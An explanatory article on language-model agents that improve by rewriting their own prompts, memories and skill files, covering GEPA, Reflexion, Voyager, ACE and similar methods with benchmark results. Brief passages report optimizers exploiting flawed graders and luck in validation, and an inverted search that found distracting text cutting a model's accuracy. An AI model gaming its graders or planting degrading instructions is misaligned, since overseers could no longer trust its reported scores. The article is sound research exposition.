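# Self-improving AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and workflows

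## What does it mean for an agent to improve itself without retraining?

A self-improving AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that uses its past work to change itself so that it does later work better. Some of these systems retrain the model. Others leave the model unchanged and edit only the text and code around it: the instructions, the saved notes, the tools, and sometimes the program that runs the whole system. Retraining a large model after every working session would be prohibitively expensive, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that training on a handful of recent interactions tends to weaken a model's general abilities. Editing a text file costs little and takes effect with the next task, and a person can read or delete the edit.

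### A fixed model in a loop

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each word fragment (or token) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the answer one token at a time. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay the same unless someone trains the model again, so a model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

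An agent's context can change while its model's weights stay fixed. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens the model receives when it generates text. That includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, documents and the conversation so far. The same weights produce very different behavior in different contexts, and self-improvement without retraining depends entirely on this. But the context has a limited size, and Anthropic warns that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up. An agent therefore cannot simply keep its whole history in context, but it can write notes to a file and load them later. In Anthropic's example, Claude kept tallies over thousands of game steps while playing Pokémon and used its own notes to continue the game after each context reset.

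Anthropic's shorthand for an agent is a language model using tools in a loop. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request, for instance to search a database or run a program. The surrounding software sends the context to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the context, and repeats until the task ends. A run is one attempt at a task, together with the full record of its steps and outcome (researchers also call it a trajectory, episode or rollout). Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from 2024, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses its own next step, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has set the path in code. The distinction matters less for self-improvement than it might, because a system can also rewrite a path set in code.

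### The parts that can change

The harness is everything around the model that can change without training. It usually includes:

- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of every run;
- the memory, which holds notes from earlier runs along with some method for choosing which ones to load;
- skills, which are saved procedures, in words or in code, that the agent can load for a later task;
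- the tools, and the descriptions from which the model works out how to call them;
- the control code, which runs the loop and settles such matters as what goes into the context, when to retry and when to stop.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the same thing a scaffold. It excludes half-finished plans and the conversation in progress, which can strongly affect what an agent does next, because the system normally discards them when the task ends. An agent that hits an error and tries another command has adapted, but it will start the next task from the same place and may well hit the same error. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to finished work as well. Revising a draft improves the agent only if the revision also changes something that later runs will use. Another survey, *The Path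 to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), defines a self-improving system as one that turns experience and feedback into persistent updates to its components.

Chen and colleagues put this into symbols. They borrow the idea of a policy from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. A policy is a rule that takes a situation and gives the probability of each possible response. For an agent the policy has two parts, π(θ, c), where θ (theta) stands for the weights and c for the harness. A change to either part changes how the agent behaves. If θ stays fixed, all the learning has to go through c:

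c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t))

Here t counts tasks in order of arrival. The agent starts with harness c(0) and uses harness c(t) for task t. H(t) is the experience so far, which consists of the request, the full record of the run and a reward for every task up to and including t. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The function f, which they call the evolver, takes the old harness and the experience and produces the next harness. It can use all of the history, but most existing methods use only part of it. In practice f often combines ordinary code with calls to a language model, which reads the records and drafts the changes.

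The rule does not include the weights, but they still limit what it can achieve. A better instruction helps only if the model can follow it, and Liu and colleagues stress that producing an update is separate from benefiting from it.

### A refund agent learns to check the date

Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, partly because software can directly carry out actions such as refunds. In an invented example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days. Its agent has one tool to look up orders and another to pay refunds, and its prompt includes an instruction to check that the customer bought the item. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The model looks up the order, finds the kettle and pays the refund. That night, the shop's accounting system flags the payment because the order was 74 days old.

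The control code now sends the model the run's record and the flag, with a request to identify the cause. The model replies that the order lookup returned the purchase date, but no later step compared it with the 30-day limit. It drafts a new rule for the prompt: before any refund, compare the order date with today's date, and refuse if more than 30 days have passed.

Before the rule goes live, the software replays 20 old requests to which the shop knows the right answers. Twelve deserved a refund and eight came too late. The old harness pays all 20, so it gets 12 right. With the new rule, the agent gets 19 right. It wrongly refuses a claim made on day 45 for a toaster that arrived broken. The shop refunds faulty goods whatever their age, and the old harness got this case right. The shop's acceptance test, the check that an edit must pass before it joins the harness, rejects any edit that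 breaks a case that used to work, so the rule fails. The model redrafts it with an exception for faulty goods and gets all 20 right, and the software saves the new prompt. When the next late claim for a kettle arrives, the model refuses the refund because the rule is now in its context, although its weights haven't changed.

In the notation above, the old prompt is part of c(t), and the kettle run and its flag are part of H(t). The diagnosis, drafting and replay make up f, and the new prompt, which contains the exception, is part of c(t+1).

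Every such loop needs four things: experience, feedback on how it went, an edit to the harness, and a rule for keeping or discarding the edit. Any of these can go wrong, and the feedback probably deserves the most suspicion. If the shop had scored its runs by customer ratings, the kettle buyer would have left five stars and the loop would have found nothing to fix. The rule for keeping edits also matters more than it seems to. A shop that looked only at the total would have accepted the first draft, since 19 is higher than 12, and would then have begun turning away people with broken toasters.

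### Learning while the work goes on

Online learning means updating after each experience so that later decisions improve, with no separate training phase. The refund agent comes close to this if it repeats its repair after every flagged run. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, studies a strict version in which the agent meets each task only once and has to build up reusable experience as it goes. This reflects real deployments, where actions have lasting consequences and a second try may be impossible. The shop, for example, may not be able to recover the money it refunded for the kettle.

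Continual learning also requires the agent to learn new kinds of task as they arrive without losing its ability to do earlier ones. Suppose the shop starts selling concert tickets, which have their own refund rules. Plasticity is how much the agent improves at ticket requests while working on them, and stability is how well it maintains its performance on everything else during that time. Forgetting is the loss in performance if the agent later handles kettle requests worse than it did just after learning to handle them. Chen and colleagues also count damage to tasks the agent has not met yet. For example, a date rule written for kettles before the agent had seen any ticket requests might block valid ticket refunds.

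An agent with fixed weights can still forget. The model keeps what it learned in training, but the agent can lose a lesson if a later edit overwrites the rule or the memory stops loading it. Ren and colleagues list freedom from catastrophic forgetting (the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data) among the advantages of editing the scaffold, but elsewhere in the same survey they accept that moving the learning outside the weights does not eliminate forgetting. These statements are consistent if the first refers to the model and the second to the agent.

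### From proof to trial and error

Programs that edit their own rules are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could modify and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its human user, who supplied much of the feedback by judging the results and removing bad rules by hand.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to remove the person. His program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total expected reward over the rest of its run. The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. When it finds a proof that switching to a rewrite now would bring more utility than leaving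 the code alone, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The proof has to show that switching to the new code beats leaving the old code alone, which includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later. From this Schmidhuber derives that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its utility function. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good. Some will be out of reach because of Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and many more because a real machine runs out of time or memory. For something like the refund agent, the problem starts earlier, since nobody has axioms for how customers behave. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the demand for proof impractical,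 and the company's own system instead edits its code and keeps the changes that work in tests.

Two systems from 2023 had already made that exchange with language models, without changing the weights. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model reads the record and the score and writes down what the actor should have done differently. The actor then has that reflection in its context on the next attempt. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. The feedback came from a crude hand-written check that flagged a run if the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. On a set of 100 questions, writing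 reflections did 8 percentage points better than only keeping the last attempt in context, so the reflections added something beyond the record itself.

But these were repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they show an agent learning to finish something it had failed at, which is easier than applying a lesson to a different problem. Reflexion also adds each reflection to memory without an acceptance test, and in practice the memory holds at most the last three. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

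*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did test for transfer. Its agent plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes code for it, then tries again with error messages and reports from the game added to the prompt. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task is done. If it is, the agent saves the program in a skill library under a description of what it does, and for each later task it retrieves the five most relevant programs. If the task is still not done after four rounds, the agent moves on to another.

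Voyager made its first wooden tool in 6 rounds of prompting on average, 15.3 times faster than the best earlier agent that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game, which needed 92. A version without the skill library needed 7, so nearly all of the advantage came from other parts, such as the choice of tasks and the feedback. The library mattered more for advanced tools. Iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without, and only the full version made a diamond tool, in one of three trials. Wang and colleagues then put the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and four tasks it had not seen before. With the library it succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36. The earlier agent failed all 12 attempts by itself but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. Three trials per task is a small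 sample, but the results show saved programs helping an agent that had not written them.

### Better at the work, or better at improving

In the update rule, c changes and f stays the same. The refund agent may collect a hundred good rules and still diagnose failures and test fixes exactly as the shop's engineers built it to. Ren and colleagues distinguish object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent itself. The date check is object-level. An instruction such as "when diagnosing a failed run, first look for tool results that no later step used" is meta-level, because it changes how the agent will find its next improvement. Recursive self-improvement, as Liu and colleagues define it, requires meta-level changes because the system has to improve the mechanism that produces its improvements.

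A rising task score cannot show that the improver itself has improved, since a fixed f can also produce better and better agents for a while. A direct test starts the old and revised improvers from the same agent, gives them the same budget and compares how far each one gets. Liu and colleagues report two such comparisons. The first used AIDE², a system that rewrites research agents. After three runs each, an agent it had discovered scored about 0.780 as the improver and the original improver scored about 0.782, a difference too small to separate them. The second used MetaRSI-v1, which also updates the policies by which it changes itself. It gained 7.2 points in its second term of improvement with an updated improver and 4.9 without, and 26.2 against 20.7 over five terms. These figures exclude the resources used to update the improver, which the system's developers reported separately. In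 both versions, the gains shrank with each further term.

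## How does an agent rewrite its own prompt?

A prompt optimizer is a procedure that proposes new instructions, tests them on tasks and keeps the ones that score better. The shop in the refund example went through this cycle twice, with two drafts of one rule. An optimizer repeats the cycle until it has used a fixed number of runs, and it may rewrite the whole prompt each time.

The goal fits on one line. Let Φ be the agent, Π its prompts (it may have several, one for each kind of model call), Θ the weights, x a task and μ a score between 0 and 1. The optimizer looks for

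Π* = argmax over Π of E[μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ))], using at most B runs

The optimizer searches for the prompts with the highest average score over the tasks the agent will meet, while the model's weights stay fixed. Those future tasks aren't available, so it works from a sample, which researchers usually split into training, validation and test tasks. The optimizer can read the training tasks in full, including the answers. On the validation tasks it gets only scores, which it uses to choose between prompts. Researchers keep the test tasks out of the search and use them to measure the result.

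When engineers train a neural network, they can calculate which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. An optimizer that edits text has no such calculation, so it has to propose a new wording and test it. Early optimizers differed mainly in how they generated these proposals. APE (2022) showed a model a few solved examples, asked for instructions that fit them, and kept the one that scored best. OPRO (2023) also gave the model its earlier prompts and their scores, so each proposal could build on previous ones. Promptbreeder (2023) had a model mutate and recombine a population of prompts, and it evolved the mutation instructions too. DSPy (2023) treats an agent as a program made of several model calls and optimizes all of its prompts together. One of its optimizers, MIPROv2, searches over instructions and worked examples at the same time. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt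 and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported gains for several of these methods are especially large when the first prompt is weak.

### GEPA step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added a diagnosis of what went wrong. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt, which it scores on every validation task. Then it repeats five steps:

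1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool. If the agent has several prompts, take them in turn and change one at a time.
2. Run the agent on a few training tasks, three in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, and save the full record, the score and any written feedback.
3. Show all of this to a language model, together with the current prompt, and ask it for a better one.
4. Run the agent with the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score has not gone up, throw the new prompt away.
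5. If it has gone up, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on every validation task.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average. The fourth step is a crude filter, since a prompt can easily pass three tasks by luck, but it saves a lot of work. Validation sets in these experiments held up to 300 tasks, and even with this filter, scoring prompts on them used most of the budget.

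One of the agents answers questions that require two searches, the second building on the first. Its original prompt for writing the second query was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is about a page long. It explains that the first search often covers only part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region. A person could have written this prompt after reading many failed searches, but not before.

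### What a written diagnosis adds

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information about a run. The kettle refund would score 0, and a model given only that score might attribute the failure to the tone of the reply as easily as to the missing date check. The record of the run and the note from accounting indicate that the date was the problem.

Graders often produce text like this while computing a score and then discard it. For example, a program that fails to compile scores 0, even though the compiler has printed the faulty line and the reason. GEPA gives this text to the model that rewrites the prompts. For the two-search agent, the feedback lists the documents still missing after each search, which helps the model work out which prompt was at fault.

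Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested how much detailed feedback matters. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scores zero. For a correct one, the grader combines several measures of citation quality, including whether each link works, whether the source is about the claim, and whether it supports the claim. GEPA's prompts raised the score by 0.075 on 120 tasks about unseen topics when GEPA received separate feedback on each measure, but lowered it by 0.021 when it received only the combined score. Each figure averages two optimization runs, so the sizes are rough. Making the score more fine-grained, or averaging three rounds of grading, did not improve the result on unseen topics.

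### Why GEPA keeps a prompt with a poor average

The obvious parent for the next rewrite is the prompt with the best average so far. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck: the optimizer finds one good strategy and spends the rest of its budget failing to improve on it. GEPA looks at the tasks one by one instead. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four validation tasks:

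| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

An optimizer that chose by average score would rewrite A every time. GEPA first lists the best prompts for each task: A and B for tasks 1 and 2, A for task 3, and C for task 4. Then it drops any prompt that is dominated, meaning another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates B, but nothing dominates C, because only C solves task 4. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier, hence GEPA's name. A now leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

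C has the worst average of the three, but it contains some trick that solves task 4, and a rewrite of C might add what it lacks on the others. However, GEPA still returns the prompt with the best average, and a rewrite of A does not draw on C's text. For the trick to reach the final agent, a descendant of C has to get a better average than A and all of A's descendants. If the agent has several prompts, an optional merge step can also pass the trick on by taking one prompt from each of two lines of descent. Merging raised the average on one of the two models that Agrawal and colleagues tried and lowered it on the other.

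The GEPA paper also compared the selection rules on four sets of tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts. Always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the four best raised it by 5.1.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues' main result comes from comparing GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt the same task several times, then adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each set of tasks, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores are percentages on test tasks.

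| Tasks | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise formatting instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
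| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six sets of tasks, and about six points higher on average across all six. The often-repeated figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 runs. Over its full budget, GEPA used about six times fewer runs on average. Three sets of tasks (HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA) account for more than four-fifths of GEPA's total gain, and in all three the agent makes several model calls, each with its own prompt. GRPO did better on the AIME problems, which take a single call.

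Reinforcement learning could probably have done better with more resources. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of runs with GRPO, and for most of the comparison they trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, on a simpler version of HoVer, the gap between the two methods was similar. The result is good evidence that rewriting prompts improves an agent faster over a few thousand runs, but weaker evidence about how well each method eventually performs.

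GEPA also works on models whose weights only the developer can change. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score on the same six sets of tasks from 53.03 to 65.22, while MIPROv2 reached 58.67. The six optimizations cost $86 in total.

### When the gains hold up

Bohe Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, asked how much of the improvement comes from diagnosing failures and how much from trying many prompts. The control, which is close to the older APE method, shows a model a few random training examples, has it write a prompt, scores the prompt on some validation tasks, and keeps the best. No model reads the failed runs. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control and GEPA both averaged 61.14 over the same six sets of tasks, and the control used 55% fewer runs. GEPA led by six points on HotpotQA and by almost five on LiveBench-Math. The control led on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench, though on HoVer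 it needed as many runs as GEPA. These results come from single optimization runs with unequal budgets, so they don't settle which method is better. But reading failures seems to help mainly on reasoning tasks, and a few examples may be enough for tasks that depend on stating a format or a rule clearly.

How much a rewrite can help also depends on what Giummarra and colleagues call headroom, the gap between the current score and the best score that any change to the text could reach. They tried GEPA on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 competition mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On 500 HotpotQA questions, it helped neither model. For Qwen, it found no better prompt and returned the original unchanged, and a carefully handwritten prompt did slightly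 worse than the one-line prompt on both models. In mathematics, DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the form that the grader expected. Much of that improvement therefore came from presenting answers correctly, which is useful when the format matters, rather than from being better at mathematics.

Optimizers also overstate their own success, because they keep whichever prompt did best on the validation tasks, and some of that is luck. Suppose an optimizer tries k prompts on n validation tasks and none is truly better than the original. Let σ be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the luckiest prompt will still appear to win by about

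(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA scored nine prompts on 100 validation tasks, and σ was 0.181. The formula gives 0.0181 × 2.10, or about 3.8 points. The validation gain was only 1.3 points, which luck alone could easily explain, and the prompt did slightly worse than the original on the test questions. In mathematics, the formula gives 3.4 points, the validation gain was 6.0, and most of it carried over to the test. The estimate is rough, and even a large validation gain may not carry over. SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a separate document of advice for the model, gained 15.6 points on validation with Qwen on HotpotQA but lost 3.2 on the test.

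Lumer and colleagues found a similar gap with their research agent. They optimized it on 24 training and 24 validation tasks and tested it on 500 tasks whose topics appeared in neither set. The validation score rose by 0.202 and the test score by 0.079, so the validation figure overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. The improvement was still real, since two further optimizations raised the test score by 0.130 and 0.112.

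Luck in selection, with few validation tasks and a noisy grader, explains the gap better than copied answers do. Nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, consisted of training questions and their answers. GEPA's standard instructions to the rewriting model may encourage this copying, because they include a request for all the niche facts about the task. But when Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on the 24 questions it had copied from, it gained only 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics, so the copied answers didn't help.

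*P^2O* (2026) argues that GEPA should discard memorized answers because they don't help with the validation tasks. That holds for a rewrite that contains only answers. But GEPA accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, and in the research agent, the rewrites that contained answers also added good general rules, such as checking that a cited page supports the specific claim. Lumer and colleagues then deleted the answers by hand and left the rules in. On 100 test tasks, the shorter prompt kept a little over half of the total gain, and the rest was too small to distinguish from noise.

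Optimizing a prompt can make it perform much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), the original prompt scored 62.4%, but the prompts GEPA produced using 30 training examples scored 34.0%. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting to a small training set. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Lumer and colleagues improved their results with only 24 examples. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzed about 20,000 records of prompts, questions and results, and found that failures depended on how well the type of edit matched the type of task. A higher score also doesn't show that an instruction is correct. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a prompt for logic puzzles that picked up incorrect instructions and performed better with them.

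A good prompt for one model may not suit another. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts optimized on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they improved scores by nine points, compared with twelve for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), by contrast, GEPA's prompts worked best on the model they were optimized on, and hand-written prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks tested. An agent that switches to a new model should probably repeat the optimization, or at least compare the old prompt with a plain one.

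Longer prompts also cost more to run. For Qwen on the mathematics problems, GEPA's prompt increased the total text processed per answer by 63%, although the answers got shorter and arrived sooner.

### What people still supply

Prompt optimization is now an ordinary developer tool. Google Cloud's *Optimize agent prompts* describes "adk optimize", a command in the company's Agent Development Kit that uses GEPA to revise an agent's main instructions and scores each version on the developer's test suite. Developers can also substitute a different search method or their own evaluation system.

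*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a worked example in OpenAI's cookbook for developers, describes an agent that summarizes documents drug companies submit to regulators. The example includes about 70 sections of a sample document and four graders. One checks that the chemical names in a section also appear in its summary. Another gives full marks to summaries of 80 to 120 words and deducts points outside that range. A third measures how similar the summary is to the source text, and the fourth is a language model that scores accuracy against written guidelines. If a summary falls short, a model reads the feedback and rewrites the prompt, and the agent tries again. In the example settings, this repeats until the combined score passes 0.8 or the agent has used 10 retries, after which the software alerts an engineer. People can also grade the summaries themselves,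 with a thumbs up or down and a comment.

In both tools a person chooses the tasks and the grader, which together determine what counts as "better". When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for harmful prompts, it found one that inserted trivia about honey and the Nile among the instructions and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. A badly chosen grader can cause a milder version of this problem, since an optimizer may learn to exploit its flaws. Faulty tasks can also mislead an optimizer. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* audited 74 tasks that agents often failed on Toolathlon, a benchmark for using software tools. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74, and in 35 of them the agent had also made mistakes. The audit picked tasks with many failures, so it can't show how common such problems are overall,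 but an optimizer that learned from those scores would often have tried to fix the agent when the benchmark was at fault.

The third human contribution is the decision to deploy. In OpenAI's example, a person makes this decision in advance by choosing the graders and setting the threshold. The new version replaces the old one as soon as it reaches that threshold, so nobody has to approve its wording.

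## How are workflows and lessons distilled from past runs?

Distillation into text means extracting reusable lessons, workflows or programs from past runs and storing them outside the model. The store usually holds many separate items, and the agent loads the few that seem to fit the task. A prompt optimizer instead turns many runs into one set of instructions that the agent reads before every task. That suits lessons that apply everywhere, but much of what an agent learns is narrower, such as where one website puts its refund button.

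*Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a formula for how such a store changes an agent whose model stays fixed. In slightly simplified notation:

P(a | s, M) = Σ over m in M of R(m | s, M) × P_model(a | s, m)

Here, s is the situation, M is the memory, m is one saved item, and a is the agent's response. R is the probability that the software retrieves m, and the last factor is the probability that the model responds with a when m is in its context. The agent can improve through better items or better retrieval. It can also fail because of either, so even a perfect lesson has no effect if the software retrieves a different one.

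### One web task in five forms

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest electric kettle on a shopping site that holds at least 1.7 liters. It searches for "kettle", sorts by price and finds a $4 replacement lid. It goes back, opens the category for kettles, sets the capacity filter, sorts again and finds a kettle for $24. The agent could keep this experience in five forms, each further from the original events:

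- The raw run contains every page, click and typed word, including the detour to the lid.
- A worked example contains the request and the steps that succeeded: search for "kettle", open the category, set capacity to 1.7 liters or more, sort by price, read the first result.
- A workflow has variables in place of the specifics: search for {product}, open its category, set {requirement} as a filter, sort by price, read the first result.
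- A general strategy drops the steps too: filter a list before sorting it by price, or accessories will come first.
- An executable program performs the workflow when the agent calls it.

The program might look like this:

```
def cheapest(product, category, filters):
    search(product)
    open_category(category)
    for name, value in filters.items():
        set_filter(name, value)
    sort_by("price, low to high")
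    return read_first_result()
```

The strategy would also help on a site that sells flights, where the program would be useless. But the program lets the model make one decision instead of half a dozen, and the agent can test the program. Every form after the first leaves something out, and the agent has to choose what to omit before it knows its next task.

### Agent Workflow Memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), by Zora Wang, Mao and colleagues, stores the third form. In its online version the agent starts with an empty memory and takes tasks one at a time:

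1. The agent attempts a task with any workflows it already has in its context.
2. A language model reads the record and judges whether the run succeeded.
3. If it did, a model extracts routines that other tasks might share. Each has a short description and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reason for acting and the action. The model replaces names and values with variables.
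4. The software adds these workflows to the agent's context for later tasks.

Later workflows can build on earlier ones. Once the agent has a workflow for finding a place on a map by name, it can reuse it as the first part of a workflow for finding the place's postal code.

The main test used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Using GPT-4, the agent succeeded on 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for a similar agent without workflows and 33.0% for one with human-written workflows for these sites. It also took about two fewer steps per task. WebArena somewhat favors this kind of memory because its tasks were generated from templates, and many differ only in a name or a date. The agent kept its lead on a subset with one task per template, so near-duplicates don't explain all of the gain.

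### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies drawn from both successful and failed runs, whereas methods that keep only successful routines learn nothing from failed ones. After each run, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. A second prompt then asks for up to three lessons on why the approach worked or, if the run failed, what went wrong and how to prevent it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice.

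To find lessons for a new task, the software converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the most similar past task and loads its lessons. The software adds new lessons to the store but never merges or removes old ones.

On 684 WebArena tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%, while Agent Workflow Memory reached 44.1%. It is less certain how much learning from failed runs helps. On the 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of about six tasks. Adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because the agent then reused routines that had failed. Giving the ReasoningBank agent lessons from four past tasks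 instead of one also lowered its score, from 49.7% to 44.4%.

### Why whole-text rewriting loses detail

A store of notes that only grows will eventually fill up with repeats and contradictions. A model can rewrite all the notes after each task to add the new lesson and tidy the rest, but a rewrite can also delete most of the notes and lower the agent's accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. At step 60, the agent's notes came to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

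Whole-text rewriting is fragile because every detail has to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.98, the detail has about a 30% chance of surviving 60 rewrites. The model sees only the latest version, so it can't restore what an earlier rewrite dropped. Models also tend to summarize when asked to reproduce a long text, and a single summary can delete nearly everything, as it did here. An acceptance test like GEPA's would probably have caught that deletion.

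Zhang and colleagues propose ACE, a method that keeps its notes in a playbook, which is a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and two counters for how often it has helped or harmed. One model role attempts the task. A second reads the record, diagnoses what happened and marks which items helped. A third drafts a few new items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, updates the counters and uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates. Because no model has to reproduce the whole playbook, items that aren't updated stay exactly as they were.

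With DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, ACE raised the average of four scores (two measures of success on each of two test sets) from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE learned from a separate set of training tasks with correct solutions. Without the solutions it still reached 57.2%, probably because AppWorld returns useful feedback, such as an error message when code fails. ACE could do harm where such feedback was missing, and its small edits preserve wrong entries in the playbook as well as right ones. On a task of labeling figures in financial reports, learning online without correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

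### Skill files

A skill file combines several of the five forms. In *Memento-Skills*, each skill is a folder that contains a written specification, SKILL.md, along with prompts and helper scripts. The system starts with a few basic skills, such as searching the web and using a terminal. For each task, it goes through these steps:

1. A router picks a skill. If none fits, the agent can write a new one.
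2. The model carries out the task with the skill in its context.
3. A judge compares the answer with the correct one, and the software updates the skill's success rate.
4. After a failure, a model reads the full record, identifies the skill most responsible and adds a general tip to a separate memory.
5. If that skill has failed often enough over a minimum number of uses, the system writes a replacement. Otherwise it edits the existing files, for instance by adding a check for the error it has just seen.
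6. A model invents a test case for the edited skill. If the skill fails it, the software restores the old version.
7. The agent tries the task again, up to a set number of rounds.

*Memento-Skills* trains a small retrieval model as its router to predict which skill will lead to success, because similar wording is a poor guide to usefulness. For example, requests for a refund and for a new password can have similar embeddings, since both come from a customer with an account problem. The language model itself stays fixed. A convergence theorem from earlier work covers the choice of which skill to retrieve, but it doesn't guarantee that the skills in the library are good.

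The system scored 13.7 percentage points higher than a version with a fixed library on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and 20.8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. These are relative gains of 26.2% and 116.2%, so the scores were about 66% versus 52% on GAIA and 39% versus 18% on Humanity's Last Exam. Skills transferred best to new questions when the library matched the benchmark's subject areas. The judge had the correct answers during learning, which few working agents would have. One invented test is also a weaker check than the refund shop's replay of 20 old requests.

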